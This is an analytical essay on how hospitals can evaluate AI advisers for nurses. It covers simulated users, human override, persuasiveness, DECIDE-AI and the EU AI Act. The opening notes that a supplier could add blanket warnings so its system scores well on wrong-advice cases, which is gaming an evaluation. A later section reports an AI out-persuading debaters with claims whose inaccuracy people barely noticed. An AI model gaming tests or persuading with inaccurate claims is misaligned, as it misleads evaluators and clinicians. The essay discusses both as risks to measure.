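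Even with hidden cases, a supplier can still add warnings to everything to score well on cases where the advice is wrong, so the hospital also needs the results for cases where the advice is right and the time per decision. Outsiders cannot check whether hidden cases are fair, so an independent reviewer should see them.

### Can simulated users replace people?

The evidence so far suggests that having a language model play the part of a nurse would give misleading results, even though the model could judge thousands of cases a day at little cost.

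Bean and colleagues repeated their trial with GPT-4o playing the patient. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than real participants. They were also too uniform, since in 26 of 30 combinations of model and medical problem, either all ten chose the right level of care or none did. Their scores only weakly predicted which combinations real people would find difficult when choosing the level of care, and did not predict which ones they would find difficult when naming conditions.

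In *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, Wang and Hu (2026) tested simulated users on a decision closer to the nurse's. In the original experiment, Rel-A.I., 50 people saw the start of an AI's answer and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up. The answers covered five subjects and expressed different degrees of certainty. The best simulated user's reliance rates in the main comparison differed from the human rates by 22.5 percentage points on average.

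An evaluator might tolerate that if the simulation still showed how reliance differs between conditions. But its estimates of the differences between subjects were off by 8.3 points on average. Assuming no differences would have given an average error of 4.6 points, and Wang and Hu estimate that repeating the experiment with people would give an error of about 3.5. They tested only open models with up to 72 billion parameters, so stronger models may do better.

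*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) tested a customer service agent with simulated customers. When the researchers changed only the model playing the customer, the agent's success rate varied from 67.0% to 75.9%. They also compared simulated customers with real ones on a smaller set of tasks. Tasks on which the agent had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation had a success rate of 39.0% with people in the United States, while tasks it had always failed in simulation had a rate of 30.8%. Some of the difference between simulated and real results is probably an artefact, because the researchers had sorted the tasks by their results in just five simulated runs. The simulation was also less accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English (an average gap of 20.3 points) than for speakers of Standard American English (11.7).

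*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people and found the simulated users too cooperative, which made the agents look more successful than they were. This fault is especially serious in a test of wrong advice, which depends on how people resist, get impatient or misunderstand.

Simulated users are still useful for finding software faults and confusing questions before real nurses take part. Before using simulated users to predict results, the evaluator should check them against a completed human study. Their predictions should at least be more accurate than assuming that the two advisers have the same effect.

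### When the AI should decide

The strongest objection to this approach is that protecting practitioners' judgement may lower results where the AI is better than they are. In the ward example, the AI is right in 95% of cases, well above the 85.4% that nurses achieve with A. For every 100 cases, nurses using B correct 3 of the AI's 5 errors, but they also make the wrong decision in 15.2 cases where the AI was right. Letting the AI decide would therefore be better than B unless *k* is above 15.2/3, or about 5. A is never the best of the three options, because letting the AI decide is better when *k* is low and B is better when *k* is high.

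One reply is that practitioners know things the AI doesn't. The 95% is the AI's accuracy on what is in the record, and its accuracy could be much lower for patients whose relatives have noticed something important that isn't recorded. Similarly, the models in Bean's trial scored 94.9% when they had the full description, but in practice someone has to supply it. This reply fails if the practitioner's knowledge makes no difference to the decision or could easily be added to the record. The evaluator can test this by running the AI with and without the nurse's observations. If adding them brings the AI's accuracy close to 100%, a better form for recording them may be more useful than letting practitioners overrule the AI.

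A second reason to keep the decision with a person is that patients and families need someone who can explain it and answer for it. But making a person responsible doesn't by itself make the decisions better. If the nurse has no real chance to disagree with the AI, it would be more honest for the hospital to accept responsibility for an automatic system.

The third reply is that a person might catch rare failures before they do serious harm. B's users catch 60% of them, but the hospital has to accept many ordinary mistakes in return. If nurses catch few of the AI's errors, or if a simple guard catches the same ones, this argument for keeping nurses in charge mostly fails.

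The hospital could also let the AI call the team directly and let nurses call whenever they are worried, with neither able to cancel the other's call. An emergency would then go unnoticed only if both missed it. The team would get more unnecessary calls, however, and the benefit would be smaller if the nurse and the AI tend to miss the same patients. This arrangement would be much less attractive for a treatment with serious side effects, where acting wrongly is as dangerous as failing to act.

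### Rarer errors and more persuasive AI

As AI improves, its errors should become rarer, but nurses might also find each one harder to resist. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason for concern. In three of its four experiments, people in the UK discussed a political issue with either an AI or a human persuader. The AI changed their views more than champion debaters did, even after the debaters had practised against it.

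The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to messages as short and slow as a debater's, it made about 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with participants' sense that the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

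The participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were members of the public talking to an AI instructed to persuade them. A nurse has training and can examine the patient, and the developers of an AI that advises nurses presumably want it to inform. The study also did not test whether people resist an error less when errors are rare. Its results make it plausible that a nurse would accept a wrong recommendation more readily if it came with a long, fluent argument, but they don't show how often this would happen.

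There is a limit to how much harm greater persuasiveness could do if a new version also makes fewer errors. If 5% of B's advice is wrong and its users fail in 40% of those cases, they fail on wrong advice in 2 of every 100 cases. If a new version made half as many errors, these failures would increase only if users failed in more than 80% of wrong-advice cases. Halving A's errors could not lead to more of these failures, because A's users already fail in 65% of wrong-advice cases and that rate can't double. Greater persuasiveness is therefore most dangerous where users already catch most errors.

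The evaluator can test whether a full argument helps nurses judge advice by giving some nurses a one-line recommendation and others the same recommendation with the argument. The test includes both right and wrong recommendations. If the argument raises acceptance equally for both, it is making nurses more compliant without helping them judge. Limiting the length of the advice might then help, though it could also weaken good advice.

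### What guidelines and law require

DECIDE-AI is a guideline for reporting small, early studies of AI decision support with real patients. Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues developed it with 151 experts from 18 countries and published it as *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems* (2022). Its 27 items cover much of the procedure described here. Under the guideline, researchers should describe the users and their training, report significant errors and their causes, and say how often and why users departed from the AI's recommendations. They should also report on usability and on how users' performance changes with experience.

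But DECIDE-AI governs what researchers report and does not require them to measure all of it. If they did not study how users learn, for example, they can comply by saying so and giving a reason. A comparison group is optional because Vasey and colleagues consider early studies usually too small to show whether a system works. The guideline leaves out trust and interpretability because nobody had an accepted way to measure them. It also has no item for reporting users' accuracy separately for right and wrong advice, so researchers could follow it fully and miss the difference between A and B.

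The European Union's AI Act deals with the same problem through design. Under Article 14, as quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suppliers must provide high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limitations, interpret its output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. These provisions set no test or pass mark for those abilities. A supplier might try to comply with a training slide about automation bias, although being aware of a bias does not guarantee better decisions. Results from cases where the AI's advice was wrong would be much stronger evidence than such training.

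Suppliers have time to collect these results. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the obligations for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. A hospital buying an AI adviser before then can ask for the results in its contract.
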